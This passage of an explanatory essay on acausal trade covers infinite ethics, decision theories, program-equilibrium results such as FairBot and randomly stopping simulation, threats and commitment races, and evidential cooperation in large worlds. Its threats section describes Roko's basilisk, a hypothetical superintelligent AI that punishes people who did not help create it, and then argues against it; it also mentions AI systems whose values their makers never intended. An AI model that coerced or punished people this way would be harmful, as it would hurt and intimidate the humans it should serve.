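Bostrom doubts that the many-worlds interpretation raises the expected number of distant minds, though it seems to multiply them enormously. Each branch has a weight, which corresponds to the probability that other interpretations assign to its result. Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether a certain civilisation arises. If only one result is real, there is a 50 per cent chance of one civilisation, so the expected number is a half. If both results are real, the civilisation certainly exists, but only in a branch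 with a weight of a half. Someone who values things in proportion to their weight should therefore care about the civilisation equally in either case, and the expected value of trading with it is the same.

### Simulators

In his 2003 simulation argument, Bostrom concludes that at least one of three claims is true: almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they can run detailed simulations of people like us; almost none of those that survive choose to run many; or we almost certainly live in such a simulation. He assumes that a computer simulation can be conscious. He offers no observation that favours the third claim over the other two, so the case for it depends on how likely one finds those two. Bostrom gives the third significant probability.

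A simulator would be an odd partner for acausal trade, because it could presumably intervene in our world whenever it liked. Our choices could also affect what it sees. Causal decision theory (CDT) can handle most of these interactions. But Bostrom adds that a simulator may have reasons not to intervene, for instance if doing so would defeat the simulation's purpose. It might then only observe our choices to predict what others like us will do, in which case it would resemble the predictor in Newcomb's problem.

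Many-worlds can change how likely we are to be living in a simulation. Suppose a quantum event with even odds decides whether a simulator arises, and that any simulator runs a million copies of us. If only one result is real, the chance that we live in a simulation is about 50 per cent. If both are real, the simulated copies have a combined weight of 500,000 against a weight of 1 for the originals, so we almost certainly live in a simulation. Yet the expected number of simulated copies is 500,000 either way. The change therefore matters to someone who wants to know their own situation but not, at least directly, to someone who cares impartially about all the copies.

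Another argument would support nearly every ground on Bostrom's list. According to the self-indication assumption, a person should treat their own existence as evidence for theories that imply more observers. If two theories are otherwise equally likely and one implies a thousand times as many observers, the odds become a thousand to one in its favour. The assumption would therefore favour an infinite universe almost automatically, without astronomical observations. Other accounts of how to reason about one's own existence reject the assumption.

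### Adding to infinity

Suppose that the universe does contain infinitely many good lives, each worth 1. Saving ten more lives then makes no difference to the total:

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

10 + (1 + 1 + 1 + …) = ∞

If there are infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones, their total value is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Adding up value then gives no reason to prefer any act to another, a problem Bostrom called "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics* (2011).

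Correlation looks like a way out, because one choice may go together with infinitely many like it. Recall the version of Newcomb's problem in which taking only the opaque box normally saves ten lives and taking both normally saves one. If infinitely many exact copies of the agent face the same boxes, taking one box is evidence that each copy saves ten people. But MacAskill and colleagues point out that a simple total still shows a tie:

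10 + 10 + 10 + … = ∞

1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

The tie is hard to believe, since the first outcome is better in infinitely many places and worse in none. Most proposed solutions start by comparing the two outcomes piece by piece instead of by their totals.

### Comparing people one at a time

Meacham, in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, proposes comparing two acts by finding the difference in each person's well-being and then adding up the differences. Suppose infinitely many babies each have some candy and a well-being of 2, and stealing a baby's candy lowers its well-being to 1. If we compare leaving the babies alone with stealing from one of them, the differences are 1 + 0 + 0 + …, which add up to 1, so the theft is wrong. Stealing from every baby gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, a sum that grows without limit, so that is wrong too. When the results of an act are uncertain, Meacham uses each person's expected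 well-being.

In an infinite universe, an act changes things for only a finite number of people under CDT, like the first theft, but under EDT it can change what we should expect for infinitely many, like the second. Meacham's method gives sensible answers in both cases, so it supports taking one box when everyone whose choice is correlated with ours wants to save lives.

Trade is harder, because each party accepts a loss in its own region. In the earlier exchange between a civilisation that wants less suffering and one that wants more art, each gives up 1 unit to provide 100 units for the other. Suppose infinitely many civilisations of each type exist, and our helping raises each potential partner's probability of helping by 10 percentage points. By our values, helping then changes the expected value of each region like ours by −1 and each region like theirs by +10. If we add these changes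 alternately, the sum grows without limit. If we take twenty losses before each gain, it falls without limit. Meacham treats an act as wrong only if some alternative has a better sum in every order, so on this view a civilisation may either trade or refuse.

### Expanding regions

A second method uses location to settle the order. Vallentyne and Kagan (1997) proposed comparing two infinite worlds within a finite region and letting the region grow. The better world is the one that eventually moves ahead and stays ahead, if either does. Frank Arntzenius, in *Utilitarianism, Decision Theory and Eternity* (2014), applied this to acts by comparing their expected value in each region. In Meacham's account of the proposal, an act is better only if it eventually stays ahead by at least some fixed amount, wherever the first region lies, so a lead that shrinks towards zero doesn't count.

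This method gives a definite answer about whether to trade. Trading is better if all sufficiently large regions contain comfortably more than one potential partner for every ten civilisations like ours. Knowing that there are infinitely many of each does not help to decide whether to trade.

MacAskill and colleagues use Arntzenius's method to extend their Wager, the argument that someone unsure between CDT and EDT should usually follow EDT, to infinite worlds. As the region expands, the number of lives at stake keeps growing under EDT but stays the same under CDT. For any credence in EDT above zero, the Wager therefore favours EDT once the region is large enough. A finite universe might contain too few correlated agents for this to hold when the credence is very small. The two theories also no longer need to value a life equally, since the argument works with any finite exchange rate between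 them.

This makes the Wager harder to accept. A small chance that the universe is infinite would also be enough, because the expected number of correlated agents would still grow without limit with the size of the region. Someone 99.9 per cent sure of CDT and 99.9 per cent sure that the universe is finite would have to act as though both beliefs were false. People who already distrusted the Wager because it relies on tiny probabilities have more reason to distrust it here.

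The method also makes value depend on where people are. Suppose we rearrange the universe without changing anyone's well-being, so that the people saved by agents who tend to choose the opposite of what we choose are closer to us than those saved by agents who tend to choose as we do. The method may now recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with the Pareto principle, which implies that two worlds are equally good if they contain the same people and each person fares equally well in both. But they cite work by Amanda Askell showing that anyone who keeps this principle, along with some other plausible assumptions, must accept that many infinite worlds can't be ranked against each other, even as equally good. They therefore claim only that people who want to avoid such unrankable worlds will probably hold a view that supports the Wager.

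### Weights, averages and larger numbers

Expanding regions are little use for comparing branches of the quantum world, because there is no distance between branches. Branch weights can be used instead. They add up to 1, so if each branch holds a limited amount of value, the weighted total is finite and can be compared with other totals by ordinary arithmetic. Correlated choices in other branches then count in proportion to the weight of those branches.

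One can also weight places by distance, so that remote ones count for less. MacAskill and colleagues note that the Wager survives this if the weights do not fall too steeply. If they fall steeply enough, even our nearest copies would count for almost nothing, and so would our acausal influence through them. But a civilisation that discounts this steeply has largely given up the universe-wide values that made trade worthwhile.

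If only the average across regions mattered, acausal influence would be the only influence worth having. Suppose that one region in a million contains an agent who faces the medicine boxes and becomes one percentage point more likely to take one box if we do. Each such agent adds 0.088 expected lives, so taking one box raises the average by 0.088 lives per million regions. Saving ten people here, with no correlated agents, doesn't change the average over infinitely many regions. On this view, rescuing a stranger would be pointless unless it was evidence of rescues elsewhere, which seems a good reason not to rely on averages alone.

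A different approach keeps totals but uses hyperreal numbers, which extend ordinary numbers to include infinite ones of different sizes. If *N* is infinite, then *N* + 10 is greater than *N*, and 10*N* is greater still. Local acts therefore count, and correlated acts count for infinitely more. Bostrom discussed this approach in *Infinite Ethics*, and MacAskill and colleagues think it too would support the Wager. *Evaluating the Infinite* builds infinite sums out of sequences of finite ones, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … becomes the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. This again requires an order in which to count the places. According to Meacham, Arntzenius doubts that anyone can assign hyperreal values to worlds without being arbitrary.

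### What a sceptic can still deny

Knutzen accepts, for the sake of argument, that our copies exist and that some method of comparing infinite worlds works, but denies that we can change the overall pattern. Suppose two thirds of our copies help a woman called Ayumi and the rest do not. Knutzen holds that the laws of physics fix this ratio, and that by deciding to help, we only learn which group we belong to.

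This is persuasive if influence means that the ratio would have been different had we acted differently. Under EDT, our choice matters if it is evidence about the ratio. Suppose we think it equally likely that one third or two thirds of our copies help. If we help, the higher figure becomes twice as likely as the lower, and the expected share is 5/9. If we refuse, it is 4/9. Helping therefore adds one ninth of an expected rescue for each copy. If we already knew the ratio, this influence would vanish, just as it does with a single partner whose choice we know. A follower of FDT can reply instead that the laws produce the ratio partly by running our decision procedure, so a different output would have meant a different ratio. That reply depends on the impossible suppositions that FDT has yet to explain.

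Knutzen also recommends that we try to promote value only "around here", which could mean everywhere we can physically affect. Knutzen reports a compatible result from Tarsney and Wilkinson's *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, that several plausible ways of extending total value to an infinite universe let agents ignore whatever they cannot affect. This restores ordinary ethics for followers of CDT. Followers of EDT cannot ignore distant places so easily, because their choices change what they should expect there.

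A sceptic can also accept Askell's result and conclude that the infinite worlds in question often cannot be ranked. The only clear difference would then be the local one, which favours taking both boxes and keeping one's resources for local use.

It is much harder to deny that a very large universe probably contains other minds, and a finite one could hold enough of them for the finite version of the Wager. For trade, however, the sceptic can ask what proportion of those minds reason as we do, want something we can provide, and would not tend to do the opposite. An infinite universe guarantees that some such partners exist, but it does not determine that proportion.

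## How could two civilisations bargain if each can only predict the other?

Even if suitable trading partners exist, a civilisation has to work out what to offer them and whether they would give anything in return. If it has reason to think they decide as it does, it could treat its own decision as evidence of theirs. Otherwise, each side has to predict the other.

### From a guess to a delivery

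We can call the earlier civilisation that wants less suffering the Healers, and the one that wants more art the Artists. With one unit of effort, each can produce 1 unit of value for its own aims or 100 for the other's. The Healers have never observed the Artists, so they use physics, biology and their own society's history to estimate which kinds of civilisation tend to arise and survive. They then estimate what each kind wants and which of those things it would struggle to make for itself, and predict how each kind would respond to them. If the prospects are good enough, the Healers establish a society of artists, even though they will never learn whether anyone repaid them.

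Predicting the response is the hardest part, because a bargain requires a conditional response. If the Artists would relieve suffering whatever the Healers did, the Healers could keep their unit and lose nothing. If the Artists would never relieve it, the Healers would waste their unit. The Healers need partners who will help if, and only if, they predict that the Healers will help them.

If such partners predict correctly with probability *r*, they help with probability *r* when the Healers help and 1 − *r* when the Healers do not, a difference of 2*r* − 1. For Healers who treat their choice as evidence about the prediction, the threshold for *r* is again 50.5 per cent. The threshold is this low only because the calculation treats everything else about the Artists as certain.

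### Why simulation alone never ends

If the Healers simulated the Artists to find out what they would do, the simulated Artists would have to simulate the Healers, who would have to simulate the Artists, and so on without end. Each simulation would have to wait for the one inside it to finish, so the Healers would never get an answer, however fast their computer was.

Game theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player writes a program to choose on their behalf, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can take $1 or give the other $3. Mutual cooperation pays $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector gets $4 and the other player nothing. A program that runs its opponent's program and copies the result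 would do well if only one player used it, but if both did, the programs would keep running each other forever and never reach a choice.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) avoids the regress by having programs compare texts instead of running each other. One such program cooperates if the other player's program is identical to it, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they get $3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most $1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called a set of programs with this property a program equilibrium. Others had found much the same program in the 1980s.

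This method is fragile because one extra space in either text makes both programs defect. Two programmers can avoid this by agreeing on the exact text beforehand, but civilisations that have never been in contact have no way to do so, and they would not even share a programming language.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that ignore such details. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can defect against FairBot and get cooperation in return.

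Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each one's cooperation depends on a proof of the other's. They avoid the old regress because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can also prove *P*.

Let *P* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If a proof of *P* exists, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates, and *P* is true. This reasoning works within the formal system, so the system can prove that if *P* is provable, *P* is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove *P*. Each FairBot then finds its proof and cooperates, even if different authors wrote the two programs in different languages.

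An unlimited search for proofs would be impossible in practice. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, extended Löb's theorem to agents with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Two FairBots that consider only proofs up to a certain length still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

The outcome depends heavily on which statement the program tries to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settled an open question about a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The reason is the same one that makes two FairBots cooperate. Against a FairBot with the same limit on proof length, the program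 cooperates and FairBot defects. The proof relies on the fact that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns either program into the other, so they must make opposite choices when they meet. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot must be the one that defects.

FairBot cooperates unnecessarily with programs that cooperate with everyone. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with an unconditional cooperator. Similarly, the Healers would not give anything in return for help they were going to get anyway.

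### Simulation that stops at random

Even someone with the full code of a large, opaque system may be unable to prove things about it. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) showed that programs can also cooperate by simulating each other, if the simulation sometimes stops. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's response to it and copies that response. When two of these programs meet, each chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates without simulating, and every program above it copies that choice, so both always cooperate.

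If ε is 5 per cent, a chain contains (1 − ε)/ε simulations on average, which is 19. About six chains in a thousand reach 100. An opponent that always defects gets $4 when the program cooperates outright and $1 the rest of the time, or $1.15 on average, when it could have had $3 by cooperating. More generally, an opponent that cooperates with probability *p* expects

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*

dollars. This rises with *p* whenever ε is below two thirds, so full cooperation is then the opponent's best choice. Lowering ε to 1 per cent cuts the defector's average to $1.03 but raises the average chain to 99 simulations.

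The Healers and the Artists could choose a much higher ε, because they have more to gain from each other. With ε at 50 per cent, a chain averages only one simulation. A cheat would expect 51 units, 1 from its own effort and 50 from its partner's, compared with 100 if it cooperated. Partners with more to gain from trade therefore need less simulation, though an honest civilisation paired with a cheat would waste its unit half the time.

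Programs built on different principles can also cooperate, but not always. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld considers a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove against the randomly stopping program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move, so both cooperate. But a strict version of PrudentBot may require its opponent to defect against an unconditional defector with probability above 1 − ε. The randomly stopping program does so with probability only 1 − ε, so PrudentBot defects against it, and it usually defects in return. Two civilisations that both wanted to trade honestly could fail in the same way if one required cheats to be punished more reliably than the other punished them.

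Bargains among three or more civilisations are harder. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) explains that a program with two others to simulate starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. With ε at 5 per cent that is 1.9, and the tenth generation would contain about 600 simulations. Simulating one partner at random keeps the number down, but then a program that sees its partner defect cannot tell whether the partner is cheating or punishing someone else for cheating.

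Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes the depth of simulation in advance. The programs can then sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the others could limit that player to. Without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot sustain all of these outcomes. Isolated civilisations cannot observe the same random events, so they could probably sustain only some of them.

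### Source code and guesswork

All these programs can read their opponent's complete source code. Oesterheld told Filan that in practice the parties usually could not see all of each other's code, and might not want to reveal their own. Duclaux and colleagues studied what happens when programs know less. Each program gets probabilities for which program it is facing, and cooperates only if it is sure enough that the opponent is one it would cooperate with. They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that these probabilities remove.

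With eight possible programs, each requiring 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 if the information came from similarities in the programs' text rather than their behaviour. When they required certainty, cooperation required complete transparency. The exact thresholds depend on the eight programs, but partial knowledge can support full cooperation, and a small shortfall in knowledge can eliminate it.

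A theorem in the same paper looks worse for distant traders. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing anything the opponent observes, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the ordinary game, leaving aside players who randomise between programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The Artists infer what the Healers are like from general facts about physics and evolution, which would be the same if the Healers secretly kept their unit.

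However, the theorem holds the Artists' picture of the Healers fixed while the Healers change their behaviour, and causal decision theory (CDT) evaluates choices in the same way. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), a decision to cheat is evidence that civilisations like the Healers cheat, and good predictors would probably have expected it. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the Healers' decision procedure partly determines what an accurate model of them contains. Someone who accepts EDT or FDT can therefore accept the theorem and still trade if the predictions are good enough.

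Program games also avoid the dispute about decision theory, but isolated civilisations cannot. Each program receives the other as input, so what a player writes affects what the opponent does, and even a follower of CDT has reason to write a conditional program. Nothing passes between the Healers and the Artists, so their choices have no such effect. The results on program games show that conditional promises can be consistent and stable, and that the regress has several solutions, but not that a civilisation could learn enough about a stranger to use such promises.

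Some invented figures show how quickly the uncertainties add up. Let the Healers give a 50 per cent chance that the Artists exist, a 20 per cent chance that they want the kind of art the Healers can make, and a 20 per cent chance that they help conditionally. If the Artists predict the Healers with 60 per cent accuracy, the Healers' choice raises the chance of help by

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × (2 × 0.6 − 1) = 0.004

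The expected return is 0.4 units, which is less than the 1 unit given up by helping. With 90 per cent accuracy, the return would be 1.6 units and the trade would be worthwhile. Some civilisations may also hate the Healers' art and respond to it by increasing suffering, which would count against the trade.

A very advanced civilisation could improve its estimates by simulating the histories of many possible planets. It would learn how often each set of values arises and how often civilisations of each type keep bargains. But these are facts about groups, and the Artists would learn little from them about the Healers in particular. The exception is if the Healers' choice were a good indication of what their whole group does, but then the trade would depend on similarity after all.

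### Agreeing on a price

Civilisations that could predict each other well would still have to agree on terms. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any achievable set of payoffs in which each player gets at least the minimum the others could force on them. In the $1 or $3 game, one player might cooperate every time and the other only 60 per cent of the time. The first would then average $1.80 and the second $3.40. The first player accepts this because the second player's program responds to any change by defecting, which would leave the first with at most $1.

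Game theorists often welcome theorems of this kind because they show how much cooperation is possible. Oesterheld told Filan that he had very mixed feelings about them because many of the possible outcomes are bad. Having many equilibria also makes it harder for two parties to settle on the same one. The Healers and the Artists can't exchange offers until they agree, as ordinary negotiators can, so they have to guess the same terms independently.

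A civilisation could allow for disagreement about fairness by sometimes accepting terms it considers unfair. If the Healers think 100 units of gain should be split equally and the Artists insist on 60, the Healers could accept with a probability slightly below five sixths. The Artists would then expect slightly less than 50 units, so they would gain nothing by insisting on more than half. If the two honestly disagreed about what was fair, they would still usually trade.

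### Agents that refuse to trade

Some agents may refuse any terms. *Acausal trade barriers*, by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, shows how someone could build such agents. It describes two agents that would trade. One values only paperclips and the other only staples, and each can make either 1 of the item it values or 10 of the item the other values. Because they reason identically, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate and get 10 of the item they value.

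Armstrong then changes what the agents value. Each subtracts from its total the number of items it would have expected if nobody had ever switched it on. When both cooperate, the staple maker would have made 10 paperclips even if the paperclip maker had stayed off, because it could not have known that the paperclip maker was off. The paperclip maker scores 10 − 10, or 0. When both defect, it scores 1 − 0, or 1. The same holds for the staple maker, so both defect. In effect, each now values only the difference it makes itself, so it gains nothing from what a trading partner makes for it.

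People who care only about what they personally bring about already resemble these agents, and worried designers might build AI systems that way on purpose. Armstrong describes a "double decrease" in which fewer agents take part and those who remain contribute less because they have less to gain. For example, if what an agent gives up rises with the square of what it contributes, halving the number of agents in a large network roughly halves what each is willing to contribute, so the total falls to about a quarter.

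One reply is that a civilisation need not depend on any particular partner. It can make consensus goods, which many different agents value at least a little wherever the goods exist. A unit of effort spent on such a good might be worth only 10 units to each recipient, compared with 100 for something made to order. If helping raises a partner's probability of helping in return by 0.1 percentage points, exchanging made-to-order goods with one partner has an expected return of 0.1 units, while exchanging consensus goods with 1,000 similar partners has an expected return of 10. Each refusal or wrong guess about a single civilisation then reduces the return only slightly.

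### Norms instead of deals

Critch extended this reply in 2023 under the name "acausal normalcy". He argued that nested simulations are an inefficient way to reach agreement, because each civilisation can instead write out an argument about what all of them would endorse. Such an argument can support itself without a regress, much as two FairBots can each find a proof that both cooperate. Critch also argued that the most important agreements would be norms for everyone rather than trades between pairs. Simple norms are easier to discover independently than the price of a particular good.

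The norms Critch considers most likely concern boundaries, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. Such a norm would require a civilisation to get another's consent before visiting it or filling its region with copies of itself. Critch regards moral philosophy as a rough, early attempt to find such norms, though whether they would bind anyone morally is a separate question. He does not expect them to be compelling enough that powerful AI systems would automatically discover and obey them.

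Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, asked why civilisations should settle on norms when each could work out its ultimate values and combine them with everyone else's into a single goal for all to pursue. He also suggested that many participants might be AI systems whose values their makers never intended, which would make it even harder to predict what the group wants.

Critch replied that combining values would require rules. Civilisations could add their values or multiply them, and these methods favour different parties. A civilisation might also exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. These problems are a good reason to think that some agreement has to come before any merger, but they do not show that the agreement would protect the boundaries that humans care about. Humans value consent partly because they have bodies and private lives, and a society of minds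 that routinely copied and merged themselves might not value it.

### Threats

A civilisation that can make its help depend on a prediction can make harm depend on one too. The Artists might resolve to create suffering in their own region unless the Healers build art for them. Suppose the Artists would lose 1 unit of value by carrying out the threat and gain 10 from the art. If the Healers give in with probability *p*, the Artists expect to gain 10*p* − (1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. If the Artists can predict that the Healers will refuse, they have no reason to make the threat, because they would only lose 1 unit by carrying it out.

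Refusing is hard once a threat exists. The Healers might lose 5 units by giving in, while the threatened suffering would lose them 100. A civilisation that takes the threat as given and compares these losses will give in, and if others can predict this, they have a reason to threaten it. To refuse consistently, it has to choose the policy that does best overall, as under UDT. Governments try something similar when they announce that they do not negotiate with terrorists, which Oesterheld compares to a line in a country's source code. The Healers have one advantage over a government, which is that no message can reach them. They can learn of a threat only by modelling the Artists in detail, and they can decide not to model civilisations that would exploit being modelled.

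Ignoring threats may still fail if the other side predicts badly. Suppose the Artists can't tell which civilisations would give in but believe that 10 per cent would. They then expect to gain 0.1 units per target by threatening everyone, and those who refuse suffer because others give in. Refusing also doesn't deter a civilisation that would lose nothing by causing the suffering, or would enjoy it.

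It can also be unclear what counts as a threat. Most people would call it fair enforcement if the Artists stopped helping civilisations that cheat, but torturing someone in response is plainly a threat. Yet Tennenholtz's general theorem relies on programs that impose the worst payoff they can on anyone who deviates, whether or not the arrangement they protect is fair. One test is whether the Artists treat the Healers worse than they would have if they had never considered influencing them. Civilisations might disagree about the answer, and each would be tempted to describe its own demands as enforcement.

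The best-known acausal threat is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligent AI punishes people, or simulations of them, if they knew it might exist and did not help to create it. Fear of this punishment is supposed to make people help now. The argument isn't persuasive. Once the AI exists, punishing people would use resources without making it exist any sooner. A commitment to punish could influence people only if they had predicted it accurately, and nobody can model such a mind in nearly enough detail. If people ignore the idea, as nearly everyone does, the AI gains nothing from the policy. There are also countless other possible AIs, some of which might punish people for helping, and there is no good reason to fear one more than the others.

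### Racing to commit

Even civilisations that would never threaten each other with suffering may be tempted to commit themselves too early. Suppose the Healers and the Artists can each either insist on most of the gains from trade or be willing to yield. If both are willing to yield, they get 50 units each. If only one insists, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If both insist, they don't trade and get nothing. Once the Artists have irrevocably committed to insisting, the Healers do best to yield, since 20 is better than nothing. The reverse is also true, so each side wants to commit first.

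Between civilisations that cannot communicate, which one is "first" depends on the order of their reasoning, not on dates. The Artists are first if they settle their policy before predicting the Healers, and the Healers then predict that policy and adapt to it. The side that thinks further ahead can therefore end up with less, which gives both sides a reason to commit after very little thought. If neither can predict the other and both choose at random, the only stable probability of insisting is 60 per cent. Both then insist 36 per cent of the time, and each can expect an average of 32 units instead of 50.

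Program games remove part of this problem, because both programs exist before either reads the other. But civilisations face it again when they decide what programs to write. A civilisation could refuse to commit to any division until it had considered what others would find fair, and resolve never to yield to anyone who committed sooner. This is also an early commitment, though a less greedy one. It should deter partners who predict it before choosing their own policy. If a partner has already committed without predicting anyone, however, both sides end up with nothing.

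## Can similarity alone produce cooperation, and how much?

A trade with one specific civilisation can fail if either side predicts the other badly. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) avoids this risk by relying on similarity alone. A civilisation helps strangers because its decision to help is evidence that other strangers elsewhere, who reason similarly, will help it.

Oesterheld illustrates this with a variant of Hofstadter's game. Twenty players who think alike about such problems must each choose, without communicating, between giving every other player $2 and taking $5 for themselves. Each receives $38 if they all give and $5 if they all take. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by taking. But if a player's decision to give makes each of the other nineteen more likely to give by an amount *q*, it brings an expected $38*q* (19 × $2 × *q*). This exceeds $5 once *q*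 is above about 13 per cent. With 2,000 players, the threshold would be about 0.13 per cent.

### The argument

Oesterheld's case for applying this to the whole universe has six premises:

1. The universe contains a great many agents whom we can never affect or hear from.
2. Some of them decide whether to help strangers in much the same way as we do, so our decision is evidence about theirs, and we should take such evidence into account when we choose.
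3. Some of these agents want different things from us.
4. Both they and we care about what happens in places beyond our reach.
5. Both they and we can find out roughly what the others want, and can sometimes provide it at little cost.
6. If we all help each other in this way, each of us gets more of what we want than if we all serve only our own aims.

The conclusion is that we should help these agents achieve their aims whenever they would gain much more than we would lose.

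The argument needs only modest knowledge of what others want. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about this, mainly by studying how biological and cultural evolution shape values. The combination of premises 2 and 3 is the most doubtful part, because the agents most like us may also want the same things we do.

Most agents in the universe have probably never considered any of this. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99 per cent of them have no correlation with us at all, and argues that cooperation still pays if the rest are numerous enough. However, this depends on where the help goes. In Oesterheld's calculation, each cooperator helps *k* others, chosen at random from *n* perfectly correlated cooperators. Each therefore has a *k*/*n* chance of receiving help from any given cooperator, and expects help from *k* of them in total. Helping is the better choice when

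*k* × (benefit to each recipient) > (what the helper could have done for itself)

If only a tenth of the help served cooperators' aims and the rest went to agents who never help anyone, the benefit would have to be ten times as large. A civilisation can reduce this waste by providing things that cooperators and non-cooperators both value.

Some agents might also tend to do the opposite of what we do, but there is a limit to how common this can be. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same. Oesterheld generalises this using covariance, which measures how much two choices vary together. If we count cooperating as 1 and defecting as 0, the covariance between two agents' choices is at most 1/4. Among *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs can be as high as 1/4, but it cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)). An average agent's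 covariances with all the others can therefore add up to nearly *n*/4 but never to less than −1/4. So in a large universe, an average agent can have enormous influence towards the choice it makes, but only a little towards the opposite one. This doesn't show that our own correlations are positive, since we may not be average.

### Helping those who cannot help in return

People usually cooperate with those who may one day help them, but ECL does not need this. Suppose six players sit in a circle, and each can either give the next player $5 or take $2. If they all give, each receives $5 from the player before. If the game is played only once, a player who considers only the effects of their own choice takes the $2. Repeating the game allows rewards and punishments, but a reward for one player's generosity has to pass through everyone else in the circle to reach them, and one unreliable player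 can stop it. If the players reason alike, only the correlation between each player's choice and the previous player's choice matters, so the size of the circle makes no difference.

The players could instead stand in a long line, without knowing their positions. The first player can receive nothing, and the last has nobody to help. Even if the game were repeated, no player could repay the one before them. But a player who gives can expect that the player before them probably gives too, and so expects about $5 instead of $2. A civilisation can therefore have reason to help a much weaker one that could never do anything for it, because a stronger one may be making a similar decision about whether to help it.

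This reasoning can break down if everyone knows their position. The first player knows that nobody will give them anything, so they take the $2. The second can work this out and takes the $2 too, as does each player after them. Oesterheld answers that the players should follow the policy they would have chosen before learning their positions, as in updateless decision theory (UDT). Without this, a civilisation that discovered it was the most powerful in the universe would lose its reason to cooperate. Such a discovery seems unlikely when most of the universe is out of sight, but a civilisation could still come to believe it was the most powerful.

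Cooperators can safely refuse to help agents who do not cooperate on the basis of similarity, because every cooperator knows that this rule will not exclude it. Any narrower rule is risky. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who wants everyone to cooperate except people called Dennis. Dennis favours this rule because it benefits him, and the other players have equivalent reasons to exempt themselves. If Dennis exempts himself for this reason, that is evidence that the others will do the same.

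For the same reason, nobody has to check whether anyone else has cooperated. On Earth, a good deed often benefits the person who does it only if other people find out, so people and governments spend effort on appearing cooperative. Civilisations that cannot observe each other gain nothing from appearing cooperative, and one that helps half-heartedly should expect the others to do the same.

The lack of checking also means a civilisation that misunderstands what strangers want will never hear a complaint, and may go on producing something useless forever. Similar civilisations may make similar mistakes. ECL gives them a reason to try hard to understand what strangers want, but not the feedback that ordinary traders rely on.

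### Why everyone should pursue the same compromise

A civilisation that accepts the argument still has to decide how much to do for others. Oesterheld's demanding answer is that every cooperator should pursue the same compromise among all the cooperators' values, without favouring its own.

Suppose the Healers, who want less suffering, and the Artists, who want more art, can each produce either 10 units of what they want or 15 units of what the other wants. If each group counts its own units double, it compares 20 with 15 and keeps the 10. If each counts both groups' units equally, it produces the 15 for the other, and both end up with 15. Each group therefore gets more of what it wants when neither favours itself. Any smaller bias has the same effect on a smaller scale.

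A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi says what form the compromise must take. Let *u*<sub>1</sub> to *u*<sub>n</sub> be numerical measures of how good an outcome is by each party's values. If the compromise ranks one option at least as high as another whenever every party does, then it amounts to maximising a weighted sum:

*U* = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>n</sub>*u*<sub>n</sub>

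Here each *λ* is the weight on one party's values. Treutlein proved that if all parties use the same positive weights, and each party's good adds up across separate regions, no party can gain without another losing. If they use different weights, and can trade one party's good for another's smoothly, they miss some possible gains.

The weights are hard to choose. Multiplying the Artists' numbers by 100 would describe the same preferences but make art dominate the sum. We could rescale everyone's numbers so that their worst outcome scores 0 and their best scores 1. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who made such a bargain with a beggar would spend half the fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little back, so the millionaire would have no reason to agree.

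Oesterheld thought it more promising to give everyone's numbers the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Treutlein found a case where this fails too. One player can give up 1 unit to provide 3 for another, who can do nothing useful in return. Their numbers already have the same variance, so under this rule the first player should make the sacrifice. But that isn't a trade, and a player who cares only about its own aims would refuse.

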